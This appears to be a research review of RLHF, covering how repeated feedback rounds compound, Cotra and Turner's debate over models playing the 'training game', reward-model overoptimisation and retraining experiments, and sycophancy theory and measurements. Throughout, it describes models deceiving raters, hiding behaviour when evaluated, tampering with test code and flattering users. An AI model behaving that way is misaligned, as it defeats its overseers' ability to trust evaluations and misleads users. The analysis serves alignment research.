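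After k rounds the exponent is kβ × reward. The constants are the same for every answer to a given prompt, so their product only makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is the same policy that a single round would produce at pressure kβ. The table uses β = 1 and the logarithm of the approval rate as the reward. In the earlier two-answer case, three rounds at β = 1 raise the false answer's share from 20% to 40%, 65% and then 83%, which matches its share after a single round at β = 3.

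So repeating a round with an unchanged reward corrects nothing and only pushes the policy further toward what that reward favors. The rounds compound only if each one starts from the previous round's policy and measures the KL penalty from there. If the developers go back to the original policy each time, the true share in the table stays at 75%.

If the reward changes between rounds, the exponents add up, so the final policy depends on the sum of all the rewards. Errors therefore do more harm when they repeat. Over 100 rounds at β = 1, an error that favours the same false answer by 0.1 every time adds 10 to the exponent, while independent errors of typical size 0.1 mostly cancel and add up to only about 1.

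The example assumes that raters prefer convincing falsehoods to the truth, which is the point in dispute. The speed of the decline depends on the strength of that preference. If raters approved 71% of the convincing falsehoods instead of 80%, the falsehoods would take 127 rounds to overtake the truth. A theorem by Shapira and colleagues gives a general condition for this kind of shift.

If raters in the example rejected every crude falsehood from the start, the share of true answers would be 84% after one round but still 29% after twenty. Punishing crude lies doesn't change the ratio of true answers to convincing lies, which depends only on how raters treat those two. In a real network, unlike in the table, answers share the same parameters. A penalty for one crude lie could therefore weaken lying in general or strengthen a habit of lying only when nobody will notice, but we can't predict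 which from the table.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that those computations need not be about reward. In his view, Cotra and others misunderstand this when they write as though a trained model will try to get reward.

He gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button when it puts rubbish in a bin. The button press strengthens the computations active in the robot's network at the time, which are about rubbish, bins and how to get from one to the other. The robot may later come to understand the button, but by then its decisions depend on where the rubbish is. If it pressed the button itself, it would gradually turn into a system that cares about buttons, so a robot that wants the rubbish put away has a reason not to press it.

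Humans offer a comparison with trained AI systems. In the comments on Cotra's essay, Turner points out that neuroscientists know direct brain stimulation can produce intense reward, yet they don't wire up their own brains. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but produced creatures that want food, company and status.

Cotra replies that her claim is about the model's behaviour, and that she has no firm view on whether it would value reward for its own sake. She describes playing the training game as "a filter over models", meaning that models with many different motives could pass through it. One might want reward, another might want to be released, and a third might have a jumble of drives that happen to produce the same answers. Turner asks what does the filtering, since developers would be unlikely to discard an impressive system for missing a reward once. Cotra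 answers that gradient descent does, because it adjusts the parameters after every batch of answers, whether or not developers are choosing between models.

The dispute over goals matters a great deal to Cotra's prediction of a takeover, but much less to truthfulness. By Turner's own account, if raters approve of a room that looks tidy, a robot that once pushes the rubbish under a rug will do it more often. Nothing in the table above has a goal. Turner distinguishes models that pursue the reward signal from models that find unintended ways to satisfy a task, such as writing the expected test results into a program, and he accepts that the second happens often. His objection therefore makes it less likely that a model will plan around its reward, but gives little reason to expect that the model will tell the truth when its raters prefer something else.

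The two kinds of model are also less different than the distinction might suggest. One reader, commenting on Turner's follow-up essay *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, argues that models are increasingly intent on "solving the task", where the task means something closer to the reward than to what people intended, so that tampering with the test code counts as solving it. The reader doubts that current models would seize control of their reward signal, but thinks a stronger version of this tendency could make reinforcement learning unsafe for similar reasons.

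Turner has since withdrawn his assumption that a system early in training has no concept of reward, which implied that training could not strengthen thoughts about it. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Cotra made this point in her 2022 appendices, where she rejected the comparison between such a model and an impressionable child. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a model that mainly pursues the reward signal.

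### How far selection arguments go

Turner also distrusts arguments of the form "training selects for X, so we will get X". He notes that a wolf with a sniper rifle would have a great advantage over other wolves, but no series of mutations would produce such a wolf. Training can only reinforce what a model actually does. If a game has a glitch that gives a million points for 300 precise moves in a row, a player that never stumbles on the sequence will never learn it.

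This objection is much stronger against kinds of deception that are rare or absent when feedback training begins. In the table, convincing falsehoods start at 10% and overtake the truth after 14 rounds. That would take 48 rounds if they started at 0.1%, and about 150 if they started at one in a billion. If they started at zero, they would never appear. An elaborate plan to alter the company's records may well start at zero, but plausible falsehoods do not, because language models learn to produce them from ordinary text before any rater is involved.

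Selection can also produce concealment without any planning. Ngo and colleagues mention a 2001 experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The organisms evolved to recognise when the researchers were evaluating them, stop the unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. The experiment doesn't show how often feedback training produces concealment, because it involved mutation and selection among many programs, whereas gradient descent adjusts one network.

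It is also uncertain how a model will behave outside training. Selecting for approval selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied approval in the training data. If a robot always finds its reward next to a red object, we cannot tell from the data whether it has learned to seek the reward or the object. Turner concludes that nobody can predict how a model will generalise without studying the details of the network and its training. That is a fair objection to confident forecasts of disaster, but it applies equally to confident forecasts of honesty. And on questions where raters rewarded a falsehood, the training data do distinguish telling the truth from appearing truthful, because only appearing truthful was rewarded.

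A reader of Cotra's essay objected that a model that learned early on to be helpful would already earn high rewards, so there might be too little pressure to change it. Cotra answered that in nearly every complex task a model could do slightly better by being a little less than fully forthright, so the pressure would never stop. The reader found this fairly convincing, but still wondered whether training would replace the helpful habits or only add exceptions to them. If Cotra is right, the optimists' argument that later training leaves early rules in place gives little reason to expect honesty to last.

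### What would change Cotra's mind

Cotra admits that the two sides could draw opposite conclusions from the same results for years. If developers train out a fault and similar faults stop appearing, optimists will think the model has learned the intended behavior. She would expect the same pattern from a model that had learned which faults the tests detect.

In the appendices, she says that she would mainly be persuaded by a flaw in her reasoning, for instance a strong argument that gradient descent favours honest habits enough to make up for their lower reward. A certain kind of experiment would also move her if researchers could repeat it in many areas. They would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognising red, and then choose a reward that favours using it, such as a reward for approaching red objects. Before training, they would correctly predict that the model will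 do something else, such as approach purple objects. Repeated successes would show that people understand how a model's behaviour departs from what training rewards, and could perhaps rely on such a departure to keep a model honest.

This is a demanding standard, and one reader complained that it left almost no room for evidence. Cotra replied that she valued experiments, but found it hard to name one on 2022 models that would both change her mind and seem fair to her opponents. She thought those models lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. That reason is weaker now, because Leike's team found that Claude Opus 4.5 could often tell when it was being evaluated.

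In the same discussion, she suggested a more direct test. Researchers would train a model to do one thing, by any method, and then reward it heavily for doing the opposite. If the original behavior survived, she would find it more plausible that a model could stay honest even when training rewarded dishonesty. She doubted that people who rejected her argument would accept this as a fair test.

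## Whether retraining the reward model corrects its errors

Optimists expect a reward model to agree better with its raters after each round of retraining, because the raters keep labelling the answers the policy has learned to exploit it with. Sceptics may expect each new reward model to have new weaknesses as serious as the old ones, so that the policy moves from one exploit to the next. Or they may expect retraining to produce an accurate model of raters who are themselves mistaken. Most of the relevant experiments use simulated raters whose judgement counts as correct, so they can test whether new weaknesses keep appearing but not whether raters are mistaken.

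### How true reward rises and then falls

Measuring overoptimisation takes far more judgements than researchers can afford to buy from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a model as the rater in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). This "gold" model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

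Simple formulas fit the curves well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and let a and b be constants that depend on the reward model:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Roughly, a describes how fast the gold reward improves at first, and b how strongly the reward model's errors eventually pull it down. Under best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). It returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance under best-of-N and at about 2.7 times the peak distance under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

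Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A KL penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. It found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold reward.

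Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in a reward model. The first is ordinary noise. If the score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, then on average only half of any gain in the score is real. This slows progress but never makes the true reward fall. The second kind occurs on answers unlike any in the training data, which the reward model scores by extending patterns that no longer hold. These errors probably cause most of the fall in true reward.

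They also calculated what retraining should achieve, though they did not test it. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)), and all k rounds together give

gold reward = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

Retraining therefore adds b × d × log k. It counteracts the errors on unfamiliar answers, which b measures, but not the noise that lowers a. If developers stop every round at its peak, the formula implies that k rounds improve the true reward k times as much as one round can. This is very optimistic, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

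### Fresh comparisons from real raters

Anthropic had already tried retraining with human feedback. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the project, which began after researchers observed that reward models were less reliable at high scores, where they had few training examples. In each cycle, the researchers mixed new comparisons with the old ones before retraining. RLHF makes a policy's answers less varied, so they gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to avoid collecting narrow data.

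Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained without the fresh comparisons. But that model also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a fairer test. They trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from early models, and the other was an even mixture from early models, best-of-N selection and policies trained in earlier cycles. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, which suggests that fresh comparisons improve a policy more than the same number of old ones.

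The last reward model, trained on all the data, predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on answers from early models, 70% on answers from best-of-N selection and 67% on answers from the retrained policies. The researchers concluded that good answers are harder to tell apart. They saw this as a reason for optimism about fresh data, but it also suggests that the comparisons in later rounds are less clear-cut.

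One of the project's faults came from the instructions given to crowdworkers. Early policies told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. For harmful requests, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to pick the *more* harmful of two answers. The model learned from these comparisons what to avoid but saw no examples of a very good reply, and a stock evasive answer scored very well. More rounds with the same instructions would have produced more data with the same gap. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best answer in future.

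### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues ran the multi-round experiment that Gao and colleagues had left for future work. Their policy was an open Pythia model with 410 million parameters, first trained to imitate good answers. Their reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters acted as the rater. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices, starting from the same pretrained model every time, and then used PPO to train the policy against it.

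Every 300 steps, the researchers had both the reward model and the gold model score the policy's answers to 2,000 instructions that it had not trained on. They repeated each setup with eight random seeds, except for one setup with four. They varied what each round inherits from the earlier ones:

| What the round inherits | Options | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The newest batch; an equal-sized sample from all batches; all batches pooled | Pooling worked best, most clearly at a KL divergence between 50 and 200 |
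| Reward models | The newest one; the average score of all; the lowest score from any; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the average and the lowest score came close to pooling the comparisons |
| Starting policy | The original policy; the last round's policy; a blend of the last round's policy and the one it started from | Restarting from the original was the most robust |

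In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original one kept a positive gold reward even at large KL divergences, whichever way the researchers combined the comparisons. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. This is good evidence against the prediction that every new reward model will be as easy to exploit as the last.

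The gap did not close, however, as most setups improved little after the third round and all still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Average scores also hid part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round. The reward model was still least accurate where the policy had moved furthest from familiar answers.

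Policies that continued from the previous round did much worse. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original improved every round, with comparisons sampled in the same way. Long training had made the continued policies' answers so uniform that PPO had little variety to learn from. Blending the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average but could not recover the runs that had gone badly wrong.

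Wolf and colleagues' experiment undermines the most optimistic reading of Gao and colleagues' formula. That reading assumes that each round starts where the last one ended, and this approach failed in the experiment. Restarting the policy each round is safer because a bad early round affects only the data, but the policy then has to relearn what it learned in earlier rounds.

### More data or fresher data

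Pooling four batches gives the reward model four times as many comparisons as in the first round, so some of the benefit of pooling may come from the larger quantity of data alone. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of quantity by finding the highest gold reward that any amount of optimisation could reach with each dataset. The datasets had 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the gold model had 70 billion.

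This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%, and going from 1,000 to 4,000 would raise it by about 10%. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, which also implies steeply diminishing returns. The pattern held when the researchers randomly reversed about a third of the labels.

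Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that whoever chooses the pairs of answers knows nothing about the rewards. Retraining breaks this assumption, because the current policy's answers already reflect earlier reward models. Rounds of fresh comparisons could therefore do better than a single large batch. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that how recent the data is matters too. Their reward models trained on only the newest batch, or on an equal-sized sample from all batches, also prevented the collapse seen in the first round. But 1,000 comparisons is fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to learn much. The first round may have been unusually bad because the reward model had so little data. If so, a company that starts with tens of thousands of comparisons should expect a smaller improvement from retraining.

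### Learning the rater's mistakes

Wolf and colleagues define true reward as whatever the gold model prefers, so in their experiment the gold model cannot be wrong. If it preferred flattery, a policy that flattered more would count as an improvement. The experiment therefore tests only whether a reward model learns its rater's preferences. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their experiment, noting that people may choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

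A reward model that matches raters' preferences more closely can make the policy less truthful. In the earlier invented case, the policy starts by giving a pleasing false answer 20% of the time. If raters' choices imply that the false answer deserves one point more than the true one, but the first reward model gives it only a fifth of a point more, training with β at 3 raises the false answer's share to 31%. If the reward model is then retrained to match the raters exactly, training from the same starting policy raises the share to 83%. Researchers who treated the raters as correct would count this as a success.

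Correcting the reward model helps if raters prefer the true answer. In the Anthropic project, RLHF clearly improved the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers had told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", which may have contributed. Still, the researchers wrote that they did not expect RLHF to be the best approach to honesty.

### Does the result hold for larger models?

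Wolf and colleagues' smaller reward models were about 85 times smaller than the InstructGPT reward model that Gao and colleagues used as their gold standard, partly because of the computing time required. Four rounds with one seed took about 35 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, not including the time the gold model needed to score the results. Larger companies have run many more rounds, but *RLHF Workflow* (2024) points out that the data and training details behind Claude and Llama 2 are not fully public.

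Larger reward models should make retraining more effective, since policies overoptimise them less. Gao and colleagues saw no sign that larger policies are better at finding exploits. When they compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. They caution that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may break down for models that are.

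Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) reach a more pessimistic result in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They point out that the policy's answers become the reward model's next training data, so the policy affects its own future rewards. Ordinary training leaves out this effect and optimizes only for current reward. By the time retraining has corrected one overestimate, the policy may have moved to other answers that the reward model scores too highly.

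They demonstrated this in a small simulation. The policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the true reward was highest near one target. A small neural network learned to predict the reward from the 50 most recent points, five of them new each time. Over 4,000 updates, the policy first moved towards the target and then drifted away. Either using a larger network or keeping every past point largely prevented the drift, but keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help.

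Wolf and colleagues also found that larger reward models and pooled comparisons helped. Together, the results suggest that the endless cycle of exploits and fixes sceptics predict could happen when a reward model is too simple or stops penalising old exploits, but that developers can do a lot to prevent it. Neither experiment shows how much they would need to do for a frontier model, which has a far larger range of possible answers.

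Gauthier and colleagues also propose a remedy, which in its simplest form replaces the reward r for an answer with

r − γ × (r − U) × s²

Here U is the answer's true value, s measures how sensitive its score is to changes in the reward model, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The formula lowers the reward for overrated answers and raises it for underrated ones. Developers don't know U, so a practical version uses the change in the answer's score between the last two reward models. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the answer was probably overrated.

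Showing a fixed reward model the same exploit repeatedly is evidently no substitute for training it to penalise that exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes policies that had learned to start most of their replies with "Okay". The researchers trained a policy over whole conversations, so that the reward model saw the policy's earlier replies and could in principle mark down the repetition. The policy still exploited the same patterns as it had when writing single replies.

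Some developers limit the damage by optimising less against the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses an existing reward model without any new human labels. It leaves RLHF until last, so that the policy is optimised for less time against a reward it could exploit, and adds a penalty for length. This can keep a policy from reaching the point where true reward falls, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

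### When a language model is the judge

Developers often replace human raters with a language model, which is cheaper and can label every new answer. If this judge never changes, the loop works much as it does with a gold model, and the reward model can learn the judge's preferences, including its mistakes.

Gauthier and colleagues tested their correction in such a loop. The policy was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and a fixed model of the same size supplied the preferences. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight answers, a reward model chose one, and the policy trained on it. Another language model then compared the finished policies' answers on the 817 TruthfulQA questions. Excluding ties, it preferred the corrected policy to the standard one 63% of the time when the correction could consult the judge directly, and 55% of the time with the practical version. The practical version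 tied with the standard policy on 374 questions, so its benefit was small. These figures compare two ways of training, so they don't show whether the standard loop made the policy worse over time. They also record one model's preferences, so they don't measure how many answers were true.

In *self-rewarding* training, the policy judges its own answers. Each update may change how the policy judges as well as how it answers, and no outside labels correct its judgments. Gauthier and colleagues do not settle this case, because they treat the policy and the reward model as separate.

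An invented example shows what could drift. Suppose a model tends to approve of answers it already finds likely, and its reward for each answer is half the logarithm of the answer's probability. With β at 1, the formula for KL-penalised training becomes

new probability = old probability^1.5 / Z

Suppose the model faces 100 questions with two possible answers each. On 70 of them it gives the true answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the true answer 40% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 54%. If each round of training starts from the previous round's policy, then after five rounds the model gives the answer it initially favoured 96% of the time. Accuracy rises to 68%, but it can never exceed 70%. On the 30 questions where the model initially favoured the false answer, it now gives the true answer only 4% of the time, down from 40%.

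Such a model would appear to correct itself, and on most questions it would, but only by making its existing opinions more consistent. A real model may be better at judging answers than at writing them, as Leike's argument about checking suggests, and then judging its own answers could correct some of its mistakes. The result depends on whether its judgements contain information that its answers do not.

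Experiments with self-revision suggest that the gains can run out quickly. In *RLPE* (2026), language models wrote prompts for various tasks, saw records of what happened when another run used those prompts, and then revised them. One experiment tested whether improvements would build on each other by having every model revise ten of its own prompts. No model gained more than 3 points on any benchmark, except an untrained one that gained 9 on a planning test where its first prompts had been weak. *RLPE* measured these gains on separate test questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model's standards drift when it also grades its own work.

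### An experiment that would settle more of the question

A better test would use questions with known answers and raters who make systematic errors on some of them. Researchers could give two groups of reward models the same total number of comparisons, collected all at once for one group and over ten or more rounds for the other. They would then measure separately how well each reward model predicts its raters' judgments and how often each policy's answers are true.

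If new exploits became rarer and milder in every round, the optimists would be right that retraining corrects the reward model. Holding the amount of data equal would show how much of the improvement came from the repeated rounds rather than from more data. The most important test for truthfulness would be the questions that raters get wrong. The arguments so far imply that a reward model that predicts raters more accurately will make the policy's answers to these questions worse, unless the policy has learned a habit of honesty strong enough to persist when the reward favors wrong answers.

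## What happens when raters prefer agreement to correction

Raters can know the right answer and still prefer a wrong one because it agrees with the user. Optimists expect this preference to be weak and limited to certain topics. They think feedback will make models better at correcting people on most questions, and that developers can fix the rest. Sceptics expect training to make models agree with users more wherever raters reward agreement, and further training to increase the effect. Each side could be right about some questions, so it matters how many questions each side is right about.

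Perez and colleagues published an early test of sycophancy in 2022. As Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the user gives some personal background and opinions, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question about politics, philosophy or language technology. The models tended to agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues cite this work among several studies in which larger models were more sycophantic. But many of the questions have no agreed answer, so agreeing with the user isn't necessarily untruthful.

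Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reported that five leading AI assistants were consistently sycophantic across four kinds of writing task. The paper also looked for a cause in the comparisons that companies train on. An answer that matched the user's views was more likely to be preferred, and both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Optimising against the reward model behind Claude 2 had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the assistant became more likely to tailor feedback on a piece of work to the user's opinion of it and to repeat the user's mistakes.

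### When training makes agreement more common

Shapira and colleagues explain why the same method can push sycophancy up in one place and down in another. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let g be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't. If training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, then

new share of agreeing answers − old share = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z

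The covariance is over the starting policy's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(β × reward) than the rest. Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the same answers, and is always positive. Training therefore makes agreement more common exactly when the covariance is positive. The theorem holds for any behaviour that can be scored, such as padding or inventing references.

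For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting share of agreeing answers, m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among them, and m₀ is the same average among the others. In the earlier two-answer case with β at 1, p is 20%. When the agreeing answer scores one point higher, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.34. The share of agreeing answers then changes by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 / 1.34, or about 20 percentage points, which matches the earlier rise to 40%. When the agreeing answer scores one point lower, m₁ is 0.37 and Z is 0.87, which gives the earlier fall to 8%.

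A confident starting model changes less because the factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same answer, whatever the user believes. The factor is largest when the model is evenly split. With the same one-point advantage and β at 1, training moves an even split to 73% agreement, but it moves a model that agrees only 1% of the time to 2.7%. Strong enough pressure can still overcome this, as it did for the earlier answer that started at one in a thousand.

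When the pressure is weak, only the average rewards of the two groups matter. Under strong pressure, a few exceptional answers can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 3. If agreement starts at 20%, it rises to 36% when β is 1 but falls to 6% when β is 3, because the high-scoring corrections then make up most of the answers. Rare agreeing answers with very high scores can instead increase agreement under strong pressure. A short training run may therefore be a poor guide to the results of a long one.

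A similar formula, N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), gives the change in share under best-of-N selection. Here U is the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the given answer. As N grows, the result depends increasingly on which kind of answer is most common among the highest-scoring answers.

### From raters' choices to the reward

Under RLHF, any advantage the reward gives to agreement should come from the raters. In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference between two answers is log(P / (1 − P)), the log odds, where P is the probability that raters choose the first. Shapira and colleagues measure bias by averaging these log odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer. If a single set of rewards can reproduce the raters' choices perfectly, this average equals the average reward gap between agreement and correction.

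Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose all corrections score the same. Nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds are about +0.41 for the tactful answers and −4.6 for the fawning ones, so the average reward for agreeing answers is roughly 0.09 below that for corrections. Very weak training therefore makes agreeing answers slightly rarer.

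This exception is not very reassuring in practice. With β at 1, agreement in the same example rises from 20% to 25%, because training nearly eliminates the fawning answers and the tactful ones score higher than corrections. A majority preference is a poorer guide to the effect of training when some corrections are excellent. In the earlier example with one excellent correction in a hundred, raters would choose the agreeing answer 72% of the time, yet training with β at 3 makes agreement much rarer.

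Real raters' choices rarely fit one set of rewards, so Shapira and colleagues also allow for error. Suppose all the true and predicted choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model is off by 3 percentage points on average. Their bound then guarantees a positive gap if the bias exceeds 0.33, which corresponds to a steady 58% preference for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An answer that supports the user may seem kinder, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than using independent raters, but they did not test this.

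The comparisons that developers use seem to have a modest bias towards agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons with a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. This supports the optimists' view that raters don't reward flattery everywhere, although even a small bias can have a large effect if training optimises strongly for raters' preferences.

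### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap directly on factual questions, adding pressure from the user in two ways. Sometimes the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure, as in "I think the answer is Yes" to the question of whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In other cases, the user objected to an answer the model had already given and asked whether it was sure.

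For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128. The supportive answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so larger size did not seem to help within this range.

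These figures are rough. The instruction to support the user also changes an answer's tone, and a reward model may score an encouraging tone higher whatever the content. At least one question, which asks for the model's favourite colour, has no correct answer. AI companies often use larger, private reward models that may behave differently.

In a second experiment, the researchers sorted the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher, then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the answers, so the theorem makes this result likely. But the experiment shows that scores for answers written on instruction can predict how selection changes sycophancy in answers written without such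 instructions. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting policy across the full set of prompts.

So for these reward models, optimists are right about most prompts, but sycophancy can still rise overall. Suppose a model initially agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time on every question, and the reward favours agreement by one point on 35% of questions and correction by one point on the rest. With β at 1, the overall rate of agreement stays at about 20%, but with β at 3, it rises to 30%. This is because agreement can rise by up to 80 percentage points on the questions where the reward favours it, but can fall by at most 20 on the others.

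### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that number is negative. In the two-answer case with β at 1, m₁ / m₀ is 2.72 and λ is 1. This cancels the agreeing answer's advantage exactly, and its share stays at 20%. The researchers prove that, of all the policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, this correction gives the policy closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF. It should therefore preserve as much as possible of what the model learned from the raters.

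Calculating a separate λ for each prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts. This holds only average sycophancy steady, so it could still rise on some questions if it fell on others. Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement during training and to identify which of the user's beliefs are false. Agreement is hard to detect because an answer can endorse a claim through what it leaves out. If the detector misses subtle endorsements, training will favour them.

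The researchers did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The researchers leave open whether their smaller correction preserves more of the benefits of feedback in practice. The penalty is designed only to stop training from making a model more sycophantic, so a model that was already sycophantic would remain so.

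### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues found that several models were already very sycophantic before any preference training. They tested three small open models whose developers had published copies from successive stages of training. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user objects. Another uses Perez and colleagues' opinion questions, where a score of 50% means the model agrees with the user as often as it disagrees. A third measures whether a model giving personal advice validates the user too readily, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

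| Test | Model | Web text only | After imitating good answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Abandoning correct answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandoning correct answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Echoing opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
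| Echoing opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Echoing opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Sycophantic advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Sycophantic advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Sycophantic advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. This pattern is consistent with the theorem, which predicts the direction of change from the reward and doesn't specify how sycophantic the starting model is. But the results are evidence against any simple account in which raters make an honest model sycophantic.

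These results don't rule out that raters' preferences contributed to sycophancy. Much of the text that these small models learned to imitate was written by frontier models that had been through preference training, and Yang and colleagues could not trace any influence this had. They also found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with sycophancy, and in all three families the preferred answers scored higher along it than the rejected ones. However, OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion questions, 11.7 points, came during its final stage of training with verifiable rewards, which is hard to attribute to raters' preferences.

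Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, give preference training a larger role in OLMo 3's sycophancy. In their experiments, the model became sycophantic when its developers trained it directly on comparisons. Six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers produced at least as much sycophancy. The comparisons were neutral, and the sycophancy appeared to come from the model that had supplied the answers. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples did little to reduce it, though the same filtering worked well against other behaviours. Yang and colleagues also found that preference training raised OLMo 3's scores on all three tests, but only by two to four points.

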